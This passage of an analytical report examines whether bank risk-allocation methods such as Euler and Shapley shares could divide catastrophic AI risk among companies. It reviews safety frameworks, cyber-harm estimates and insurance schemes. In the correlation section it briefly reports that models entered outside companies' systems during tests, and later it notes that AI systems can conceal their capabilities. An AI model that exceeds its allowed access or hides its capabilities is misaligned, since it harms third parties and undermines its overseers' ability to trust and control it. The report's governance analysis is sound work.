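The Shapley rule needs neither fractions of a source nor records of which source lost what, because it works from a risk figure for every group of sources. This is also why it can allow for contagion among banks. In the version banks use, which Scaringi and Bianchetti describe, a group's loss is the sum of its members' losses. That sum leaves out catastrophes that need two sources at once, so the figures have to come from a causal model that estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if only the sources in the group existed. The 1.0%, 0.4% and 1.99% above are figures of this kind.

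With ten sources there are 1,023 groups. A bank can calculate the risk of every group of desks from one table of simulated losses, but the causal model needs a separate judgment about each combination of sources that might interact. If only pairs of sources interact, ten sources require 55 probabilities, and when these are small, the shares have a simple form:

share of source i = pᵢ + ½ × (sum of the joint probabilities of the pairs that include i)

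A route that needed three sources would be divided into thirds. The equal division follows from the symmetry condition and doesn't depend on fault or cost. If a change to A's model doubled the probability of the joint route from 0.6% to 1.2%, each share would rise by 0.30 percentage points, and B would have to answer for half of an increase it didn't cause. It might still be right to make B act if B could screen its customers' orders cheaply and A had no cheap remedy, but the shares wouldn't show that.

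Risk figures for groups that leave a source out are the hardest to supply, because they describe situations that will never occur. A's with-without contribution is 1.59% if no other company would fill the gap left by A. If there were a 70% chance that a rival would build an equivalent model, the total without A would be 1.51% instead of 0.40%, and A's contribution would fall to 0.48% even though its model would be just as dangerous.

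## Which inputs does the method need, and does frontier AI supply them?

Nobody has measured a figure like A's 1.0% for any real company. A bank can supply most of what the allocation rules need. The table compares its inputs with those for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A gap is one of degree if more data, better models or an ordinary law could close it, and otherwise one of kind.

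| Input | What a bank has | What frontier AI has | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit of loss | Money | Deaths or dollars, for the largest harms | Degree |
| List of sources | Positions in its accounts | Known companies and known threats | Kind, for harms nobody has foreseen |
| Joint distribution | Rough estimates from past losses | Assumptions, and data on everyday errors | Kind, for joint catastrophes |
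| Exposures that scale | Loans it can add or sell | Access that a company can restrict | Degree, until a company publishes the model |
| Stability over the budget period | A portfolio that changes slowly | Capabilities that change within months | Degree |
| Outcomes to check against | Daily profits and losses | Incident reports, mostly voluntary | Kind, for catastrophes |
| One authority | A chief executive | Separate companies under separate laws | Degree within a country, kind between countries |
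| Buffer | Capital | Insurance and company assets | Kind, for deaths |

### A unit of loss and a stated limit

A bank measures losses from fraud and from defaulted loans in the same currency. The closest thing to a common unit for AI harms is in American state law. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent values each death or serious injury at $20 million, which is a crude but usable exchange rate.

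Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measure cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties. For AI that automates AI research, they measure the rate of AI progress instead of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to quantify. A budget for mass deaths and very large financial losses could leave these out.

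A bank's directors also decide how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of risk limits from safety regulation, each combining a severity with a probability. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

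AI companies have published no such limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability, and none documented a process for choosing a tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no acceptable probability for such harm. xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage for misuse, but it has no equivalent for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term.

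The overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, but they depend on the evaluators' judgment and rate companies' written policies rather than their practices. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy. The finding about severity and probability is more reliable because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

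After the 2026 revisions, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still state no probabilities for cyber or biological weapons, so a regulator has none to add up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, dropped an unfinished category for cyberattacks, according to Anterola and colleagues. By April, version 3.2 no longer specified in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold for chemical or biological weapons. It instead calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Anterola and colleagues still quoted policies from 2025 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a product of severity and probability, but it gives no figure.

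### Numbers from tests and expert estimates

In 2025, Murray and colleagues proposed a six-part method for estimating the missing numbers. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into steps, estimates the risk without AI, picks test scores that indicate the model's capabilities, estimates how much a given score raises the chance of each step, and combines the results. For example, if an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 7.8% chance of success. If AI raises the chance for two of the steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to 17.5%.

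Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. A panel of human experts estimated how much AI helps for only one of the nine, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses.

Anterola and colleagues use the same structure to estimate the harm, in dollars, from public access to a model. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product calculated without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, they calculate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

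The inputs behind that figure are mostly assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. It sets the baseline figures for ten routes of attack so that they sum to $500 billion, and it assumes that AI does nothing to help defenders. About $49.7 billion of the extra harm comes from the two least skilled groups of attackers, whose phishing and common malware are the easiest for defensive AI to stop. If defenders prevented all of that, $18.2 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year is therefore much firmer than the figure itself. However, that harm is the total from many small crimes, whereas SB-53's $1 billion refers to a single incident.

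Anterola and colleagues do not calculate a total for biological weapons. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for the later, practical stages. The paper gives no figure for the number of attempts or the harm from each.

If a government adds up these expected harms, it can count one loss twice, because the losses are not always separate. For example, criminals may use stolen passwords to launch a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend replacing the sum with a tree of linked events, with each outcome weighted by its joint probability. Estimating those probabilities would again require knowing how the events depend on one another.

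Their practical proposal is a minimum threshold for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computing. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both would have met this threshold, though only OpenAI's own policy included a cyber threshold.

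A single lucky run can decide the result under this rule, which was meant to prevent that. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the Clopper-Pearson interval that Anterola and colleagues specify, one success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the line in 40% of ten-attempt tests, and two identical models could easily get different verdicts. A minimum success rate would prevent this, but regulators would have to defend the rate they chose, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

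### Harms that nobody has listed

The securities behind UBS's losses were at least recorded in its accounts, whereas AI companies mostly watch for two to four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and may miss others. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on the criterion for discovering new kinds of danger. The sources of risk are also hard to delimit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies reuse one model in many products and contexts, so it is unclear where a risk assessment should stop. A regulator could settle that by charging whoever trains the model, but it could not identify unknown dangers by making a rule.

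Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to reduce that problem. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed fictional attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. For AI, the process would run in rounds:

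1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with data on real events, publishes the result and starts on another story.

The formal part of the paper compares an analyst who follows this process with one who doesn't. Suppose the process leads the first analyst to imagine a catastrophe that would happen once in 100 years and cost $50 billion, an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it unaided would underestimate the expected loss by $0.4 billion a year on average. The total underestimate is the sum of these gaps over all the imagined catastrophes.

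The comparison assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, although Carpenter and colleagues concede that estimates of imagined losses can't be checked against real ones. If every underwriter thinks an event is half as likely as it really is, further rounds won't reveal the mistake. The paper also adds up the uncertainty of different risks as if they were uncorrelated, which would understate losses in the worst years if one flaw could set off several catastrophes. It offers a method for producing estimates but contains none for AI.

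The process can add harms to the list, but it can't show how much is still missing. The companies' shares might add up exactly to the total for the listed harms and still fall short of the real total by an unknown amount.

### Do AI failures happen together?

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses the banks' own tools, including copulas, VaR and ES. His example is an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Because there is little data on AI failures, he starts from a distribution for a similar process without AI and adds a small chance, around 2%, of a much worse result. As real data arrives, a company would revise the distribution. He simulates the business with no AI, with AI in the warehouse only, and with AI at every stage, and links the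 stages first with a copula and then with a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between states such as normal working and major failure:

| Use of AI | VaR at 95%, copula | ES at 95%, copula | VaR at 95%, Markov chain | ES at 95%, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| One stage | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| All three stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

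With the copula, using AI at every stage reduces VaR by 29% and raises ES by 25%, so whether AI makes the business safer depends on the risk measure. With the Markov chain, both measures rise sharply. The rare large failures come from Perrier's stated assumptions, one of which looks wrong. He describes the AI forecaster's rare errors as large, but they average 3.7, while its ordinary errors average about 8. The exercise shows that the calculation is possible. A warehouse works every day, so it would soon have enough data to correct the 2% if it were wrong.

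Researchers have measured whether different companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

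These studies are good evidence against treating AI companies as independent, but they don't supply the correlation an allocation needs. They measure wrong answers on tests, which are common and harmless, and the allocation needs the correlation between rare catastrophes. Pairs of losses with the same everyday correlation can differ fivefold in how often they reach extremes together, as the two copulas in the fourth section showed.

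Evidence from accidents is scarcer but more relevant. In 2026, models that Meta and Google had trained separately entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, the security firm Irregular. If the way Irregular set up its tests caused both accidents, they had a common cause, and correcting its procedures would reduce the risk at both companies. A list of sources that included only AI developers would then be incomplete, and an allocation between Meta and Google alone would assign them a risk that neither could remove by changing its model.

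The shared contractor doesn't prove a common cause. Two unrelated mistakes at one firm would look the same from outside, and so would a general tendency of capable models to go beyond the limits of a test, whoever runs it. How much the coincidence matters depends on how much of this testing Irregular does. A second, unrelated incident would have a 60% chance of happening in one of Irregular's tests if it ran 60% of them, but only a 10% chance if it ran 10%. Estimating the probability of an incident would also require a count of the tests that ended normally. Both incidents happened during tests, so they are weak evidence about whether the two companies' models would fail together in ordinary use.

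In the earlier example of two accidents with a 1% probability each, the worst-case total was 1.01 if they were independent and 2.00 if they always coincided. The studies and incidents make values near 1.01 less plausible, but they don't justify choosing any particular value in that range.

### Exposures that scale, and a year that holds still

Anterola and colleagues use something close to an exposure weight. They multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how widely the company releases it. Public access counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less than 1, and a model that anyone can download can count as more than 1, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. They assume that harm is proportional to this factor, as the Euler rule requires. To bring the $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access.

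The factors are guesses. Measuring them would require data on how often the wrong people pass identity checks, evade monitoring or steal accounts, and some of that data may not be public. Audits could narrow this gap, except where a company has already published its model for download.

Harm may also not be proportional to the number of users. Anterola and colleagues note that if AI systems carry out attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on the models' capabilities rather than on the number of criminals.

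Capabilities also change faster than a bank's loan book. On the simulated corporate network, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026. Neither ever finished the attack, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did two months later. A share based on the November results would have been out of date less than halfway through a one-year budget. Results also depend on how much computing the model is given. A tenfold increase improved them by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model's risk can rise after release without any change to the model.

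A government could deal with this by recalculating the shares at every major release, though frequent changes would make them less useful for planning. It would also need a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies often measure a new model's risk against an earlier model or a competitor's. If each of eight releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, all eight pass a test that allows a 10% increase, but together they more than double the risk.

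### What there is to check, and who could enforce it

A bank can detect a badly wrong VaR model from a year or so of daily results. Suppose one expert thinks the annual probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% and another thinks it is 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so a decade without one would barely help to decide between them, and only a catastrophe would settle the question.

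Lesser harms are easier to check, but checking them is still hard. The extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of the $500 billion baseline, which could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, so estimates of worldwide cybercrime couldn't confirm or refute an increase of that size. Counts of specific incidents would be more useful, but Ziosi and colleagues find that the existing incident databases are voluntary and don't work together.

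Nobody sets the total, either. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to do the same (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Laws passed since then largely let companies set their own limits. SB-53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which requires companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, takes effect in January 2027.

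Under the EU's AI Act, companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which asks them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission can also ask an individual company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. But as of December 2026, none of these laws allows a government to cap the combined risk of all companies and divide it among them. Anterola and colleagues found in July that no existing instrument could enforce even a shared minimum threshold.

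A parliament could create that power over companies in its own country, as parliaments did for bank supervisors. A cap covering companies in several countries would need either a treaty or governments that trust each other's estimates.

Finally, when one business line loses more than its share, the bank's capital covers the excess. AI companies could hold capital or buy insurance against a billion-dollar cyberattack, and a government could cover part of a larger loss. But no reserve can undo deaths, so a cap on AI risk would limit the harm itself, and if a regulator set one company's share too high, people outside the company would bear the consequences. The usual answer is a safety margin. The EU's code requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often leave it out.

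### Can the gaps be closed?

Optimists can point out that safety regulators routinely set limits on accidents they have never seen. Regulators approve a type of airliner without watching it fly for a billion hours, because engineers can test its parts and combine their failure rates. A regulator could combine AI test results in the same way. Terrorism insurers already put figures on attacks that haven't happened. A total measured in expected harm wouldn't need a joint distribution where losses are separate. Some decisions hardly need precise numbers. For example, public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeded the $1 billion reference even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime. The first numbers would be poor, but companies that had to produce them every year would collect better data, as banks said they did because of operational-risk models.

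The same episode also supports the sceptics. Banks had years of their own loss data, and the Basel Committee still withdrew the approach. AI companies would have less data and a stronger motive to choose favourable assumptions, because any reduction in one company's share would increase its rivals' shares. Raman and colleagues say that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The comparison with aviation is also misleading in one respect. Engineers know roughly which aircraft parts can fail and can test them separately, whereas an AI system can conceal its capabilities, and the people who misuse it adapt to the safeguards.

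The sceptics have the better argument against a full Euler allocation. Its distinctive input is the chance that sources fail together in the worst cases, and neither testing nor experience is likely to reveal that in time. Better estimates of that chance could still help a regulator find shared weaknesses, such as a common contractor. The optimists have a stronger case on expected harm from frequent, separate events like cyberattacks, because a regulator can revise a bad estimate after a year or two. But the Euler rule has no advantage there over simply adding up the expected harm from each source.

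## How do existing AI proposals divide risk, and which parts of the method could they use?

Several recent proposals divide AI risk, mostly by adding up limits that somebody has chosen. Those that set a total don't calculate marginal contributions. Some company policies reason about marginal contributions, but without setting a total.

### A $10 million budget without a derivative

The Delegation Risk Framework, a website that proposes risk budgets for AI systems, makes the strongest claim for Euler allocation. Its pages on the subject name no author. One of them, *Euler Allocation*, says the approach "directly transfers to AI safety". In its example, the board of an AI research organisation tolerates $10 million of harm a year. The board gives $4 million each to the research and engineering divisions and $2 million to operations. Engineering passes $2 million of its share to code generation,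 split among a coordinator ($500,000), a generator that writes the code ($800,000), a verifier that checks it ($400,000) and a person who approves it ($300,000).

The amounts add up at every level, but many other sets of amounts would too. The example has no loss distribution, correlations or derivatives. The only reason given for the generator's larger amount is its "higher impact potential".

These amounts are far from Euler shares, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 dangerous errors a year, the verifier misses 10% of them, the person misses 20% of those, and each error that gets through costs $100,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $2 million, which equals the budget for code generation. A 1% rise in any of the three rates raises the harm by $20,000, so each has an Euler share of $2 million and the shares sum to $6 million.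 The Aumann-Shapley rule would give each a third of the $2 million harm. Removing the verifier would raise the harm to $20 million, so its with-without contribution is −$18 million, and a risk budget makes little sense for a component that is there to reduce risk.

The risk measure is also a problem. *Euler Allocation* suggests using the probability of harm. But doubling the size of every loss doesn't change the probability that a loss occurs, so this measure is homogeneous of degree 0 and its Euler shares sum to zero. *Euler Allocation* acknowledges that defining a suitable homogeneous measure is the challenge, and that tiers such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have no usable derivatives. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, on the same site, also calls for a homogeneous measure and describes verification as the weakest link in AI safety.

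A third page, *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods*, proposes two risk measures. One multiplies criticality, autonomy, permission and impact, so doubling all four multiplies the risk by 16 rather than doubling it. The other multiplies each capability's damage potential by its accessibility and adds up the results. Doubling every accessibility doubles this measure, but it has no diversification benefit, and each capability's share is just its own term. The page's comparison of allocation rules is more useful. It recommends Euler for sources that vary continuously and Shapley for separate components. The generator and the verifier are separate components, so Shapley would be the recommended rule for them.

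### Budgets for capabilities and components

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos and Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, and their colleagues treat a company's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among the capabilities it develops. A company that wants better coding might allot more of its risk budget to cyberattacks. Experts divide the budget by weighing the expected benefits and the company's priorities. Campos and colleagues don't claim to use marginal contributions. The company then links each allotment to a test and a safeguard. In a fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must reach a stated level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

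When the budget is a probability, a company can safely divide it this way without estimating how the risks are correlated. If it allots 0.6% to cyberattacks, 0.3% to biological weapons and 0.1% to loss of control, and each risk stays within its allotment, the probability of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed 1%, because any overlap makes the combined probability smaller than the sum. However, a catastrophe that needs two capabilities at once must have its own allotment, or the budget leaves it out.

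The industry's total risk is less firmly limited. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that society accepts from AI systems. They think regulators should set it, but without regulation, they ask each company to set its own. If five companies each kept their risk within 1%, their combined risk could be as high as 5%.

Marginal reasoning could help the experts. If another 0.1 percentage points of risk would bring $50 million of benefits from coding and $80 million from drug research, the company should move some of its risk budget from coding to drug research. Banks make the same comparison when they use return on risk capital. The comparison requires estimates of benefits, which companies have a motive to inflate.

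Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the expected harm from one AI system among its data (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Each of the three components has its own budget, and the system must stay within all of them, which is stricter than staying within the total. If each budget is 4, a system with a data risk of 5 and risks of 1 and 2 from the other components uses 8 of its 12 but exceeds the limit for data. A bank could transfer an unused limit from one business line to another.

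Defining the three risks is harder. A model can't do harm without hardware to run on, and it wouldn't exist without training data, so removing any one of these components removes all the risk. Each component's with-without contribution therefore equals the total, and Shapley gives each a third in every system. Neither result helps anyone choose a remedy. Banerjee and Raju describe their split as an operational device, not a claim about separate causes, and they leave interactions to whatever rating procedure the user adopts.

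CENTRY estimates the three risks from the system's behaviour. It learns to interpret that behaviour partly from records that pair it with evidence of its cause, which can include experiments that change one component and keep the others fixed. For example, a company could retrain a model without one dataset and compare how often the new and original models behave dangerously. The difference is a measured with-without contribution for that dataset, which the company can actually remove, rather than for data in general.

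### Buffers from a risk score

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank regulation instead of from capital allocation. The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally, and scores each one by its effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1. A model with a higher score must have larger buffers, just as a riskier loan requires more capital. The buffers are precautions such as extra testing, independent audits, isolation from networks and slower deployment, so unlike capital they can't absorb a loss.

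Two more scores raise the buffers for models that behave inconsistently under attack or have had little testing. The testing score weights each hour by the tester's independence and access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative access weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only query the model count as 200 hours. A company's own staff can see inside the model, so with an independence weight of 0.5 they would reach the same total in 400 hours.

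As with the surcharges on large banks, each model gets a score, but there is no total to divide. Also like the surcharges, Mehta's scores measure autonomy and reach relative to the highest level in the industry, so if every model became twice as autonomous, no autonomy score would change. Mehta wants buffers to tighten when the industry's total ECAR rises quickly, but with relative scores that total would mostly track computing power. Mehta partly makes up for this by also monitoring test results for dangerous capabilities and for skill at long tasks.

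The score also doesn't account for correlation, so two companies that build on the same underlying model could score the same as two that share nothing. Mehta leaves correlation to a government coordinator, who would look for shared suppliers, training data and software tools, and for signs such as one method of bypassing safeguards working at two companies. This could be more useful than the score, since common causes are the hardest risks for companies to see themselves. Mehta acknowledges that the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and that the scheme could give false assurance by resembling bank regulation without having the conditions that make it work.

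### Judging a model by what competitors already offer

Some companies' safety policies use a model's marginal contribution, meaning the risk it adds given the models that competitors have already released. This is with-without reasoning, with the rest of the industry as the group the model joins.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of thirteen published policies included some form of this comparison: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The plainest version was in Meta's February 2025 policy, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". When two companies have equivalent models, neither model can meet that condition.

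Suppose five companies have equivalent models and any one of them is enough to create a 2% risk of catastrophe, because a terrorist needs only one. Compare this with five models that each carry a separate, independent 2% risk:

| How the risks are related | Total | With-without contribution of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model creates the same 2% risk | 2.00% | 0% | 0.40% |
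| Each model has its own 2% risk | 9.61% | 1.84% | 1.92% |

In the first case, all five companies can truthfully report that their model adds nothing. The Shapley rule divides the 2% equally among them.

The companies' main reason is that restraint by one of them may achieve little. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

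Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect from July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can do less safety research.

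The policy also limits how Anthropic can use the argument. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high but proceeds partly because of a marginal comparison, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison is a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that they are safe, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures.

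In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends it by pointing out that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic will now keep pace with competitors even when a release would be unsafe.

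Williams and colleagues raise more specific objections. A company has to know what a competitor's model can do, how good that model's safeguards are, and what would happen to the total risk if the company weakened its own safeguards. Companies struggle to assess the first two even for their own models. For misuse, the claim that total risk stays the same also assumes that criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using two models together. For accidents, the claim fails if more users mean more harm. For loss of control, a second model with a 1% risk could double the total, as in the second row of the table.

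They also warn that small increases can accumulate, and that the least careful company sets the standard for the others. The table shows how this could happen. Suppose each company thinks the benefits of its own model justify at most 0.3 percentage points of extra risk. Each adds no risk if the others release, so all five release. Their combined benefits justify 1.5 points of risk, but the total risk is 2 points. If a regulator charged each company for its Shapley share of 0.4 points, none would release, which is the better outcome by their own judgment.

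Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

The companies are right about how much risk one of them prevents by stopping alone, but that figure isn't the company's share of the responsibility. Shapley shares don't solve the problem by themselves, because a company that holds back while the other four release still prevents nothing. An agreement or a regulator has to enforce the shares. Until one does, companies that publish a marginal figure should also publish the total risk and what that total would be if every company made the same decision.

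### Schemes that divide money

Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared liability divide the cost of an accident, not its probability. Of the three, insurance suits the Euler rule best because an insurer has one pool of capital, measures losses in dollars, and can cover a fraction of a risk. It can charge each customer the expected claim plus the cost of the capital that the customer's policy uses.

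Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim caused by AI. It holds capital equal to three standard deviations of total claims, which costs it 10% a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is $9.9 million, and each customer pays $100,000 for the expected claim and about $30,000 for capital. Suppose instead that half of each customer's risk comes from a flaw in one AI model they all use. Expected claims are the same, but the standard deviation rises to $70.5 million and each customer's charge for capital rises to about $212,000. Customers who switched to a different model would pay less, so the premium would discourage dependence on a common model.

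But the insurer would hold $212 million in capital and would owe $1 billion if the flaw caused claims from everyone at once. A prudent insurer would cap or exclude such losses, which would leave the worst cases uncovered.

A catastrophe bond can cover some catastrophic losses. Investors deposit money, which pays for damage if a specified event occurs. Otherwise they get it back with interest. If a $500 million bond has a 1% chance of paying out each year, investors expect to lose $5 million a year, and they might demand $20 million a year for taking the risk. Because the money is already set aside, no allocation rule is needed to guarantee payment. An investor who holds bonds from five AI companies should still demand more if one event could trigger all of them, which amounts to charging for each bond's marginal contribution to the portfolio's risk. The bond's price would give regulators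 an outside estimate of the risk, but they couldn't read it directly as a probability because it includes the investors' compensation. The event must also be easy to define, and a disaster that disrupted financial markets would be hard to insure with these bonds.

Under shared residual liability, the rest of the industry pays what the responsible company can't. American nuclear operators already have such a scheme under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all operators contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor.

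Suppose an AI accident costs $50 billion and the company responsible can pay only $20 billion. If four competitors split the remaining $30 billion equally, each pays $7.5 billion, so each has a reason to report dangerous practices at the others. With equal shares, a careful company pays as much as a reckless one. Shares based on estimated risk would reward care, but the companies would dispute the estimates. Shares based on revenue or computing power are easier to check and are probably the better choice, because the main purpose is to make the companies watch each other.

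### Where marginal contributions could help now

Insurers can already use Euler shares for AI losses that are measured in dollars and small enough to cover. A single company can also use them internally, because it has the authority to restrict its own products and the records to estimate their risks.

A third use is to rank the sources of risk in an explicit model. Nuclear engineers do this with fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. They calculate how fast the probability of an accident changes with each part's failure rate, and how far that probability would fall if the part never failed. These are the derivative and the with-without contribution, but here they don't have to add up to the total risk. An AI developer could rank its safeguards the same way to decide which to improve first.

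### A worked case with three AI agents

All numbers in the following example are invented. A company sells three AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers without step-by-step supervision. One writes code, one makes payments and one answers support requests. The company wants to know which agent to expand and where to spend money on safeguards.

It first chooses a measure. Its main worry is a very bad year, so it uses expected shortfall (ES) over the worst 5% of years, in millions of dollars of compensation and repairs. It then estimates the inputs from its records, tests and expert judgement:

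| Agent | Chance of a serious incident in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4% | 60 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Payments | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Support | 10% | 30 | 3.0 | 2 |

The company also checks that losses grow in proportion to exposure, as the Euler rule requires. Here an incident affects every customer connected to the agent, so 10% more customers would make the loss 10% larger without changing its probability.

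Next it lists every combination of incidents, starting with the assumption that they are independent, and sorts the combinations by loss:

| Incidents in the year | Loss | Probability | Part within the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 190 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Coding and payments | 160 | 0.036% | 0.036% |
| Payments and support | 130 | 0.096% | 0.096% |
| Payments only | 100 | 0.864% | 0.864% |
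| Coding and support | 90 | 0.396% | 0.396% |
| Coding only | 60 | 3.564% | 3.564% |
| Support only | 30 | 9.504% | 0.040% |
| None | 0 | 85.536% | 0% |

An agent's share is its average loss over the worst 5%. Coding incidents occupy 4 of the 5 percentage points, so the coding agent's share is 60 × 4/5 = 48. The payments agent's share is 100 × 1/5 = 20. Support incidents occupy 0.536 points, so the support agent's share is 3.2. The three shares add up to 71.2.

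The company expects a profit of 17, a 24% return on the total. The coding agent earns 25% on its share, payments 15% and support 62%. On these figures, the company should expand support first.

It then tests the assumption of independence. The coding and support agents use the same third-party software tool, so a flaw in it could cause incidents at both. The company keeps each agent's own probability fixed and varies how often a coding incident comes with a support incident:

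| Coding incidents that also affect support | Coding share | Payments share | Support share | Total | Return on support's share | Company's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 71.2 | 62% | 24% |
| 50% | 48.0 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 80.7 | 16% | 21% |
| 100% | 48.0 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 92.6 | 8% | 18% |

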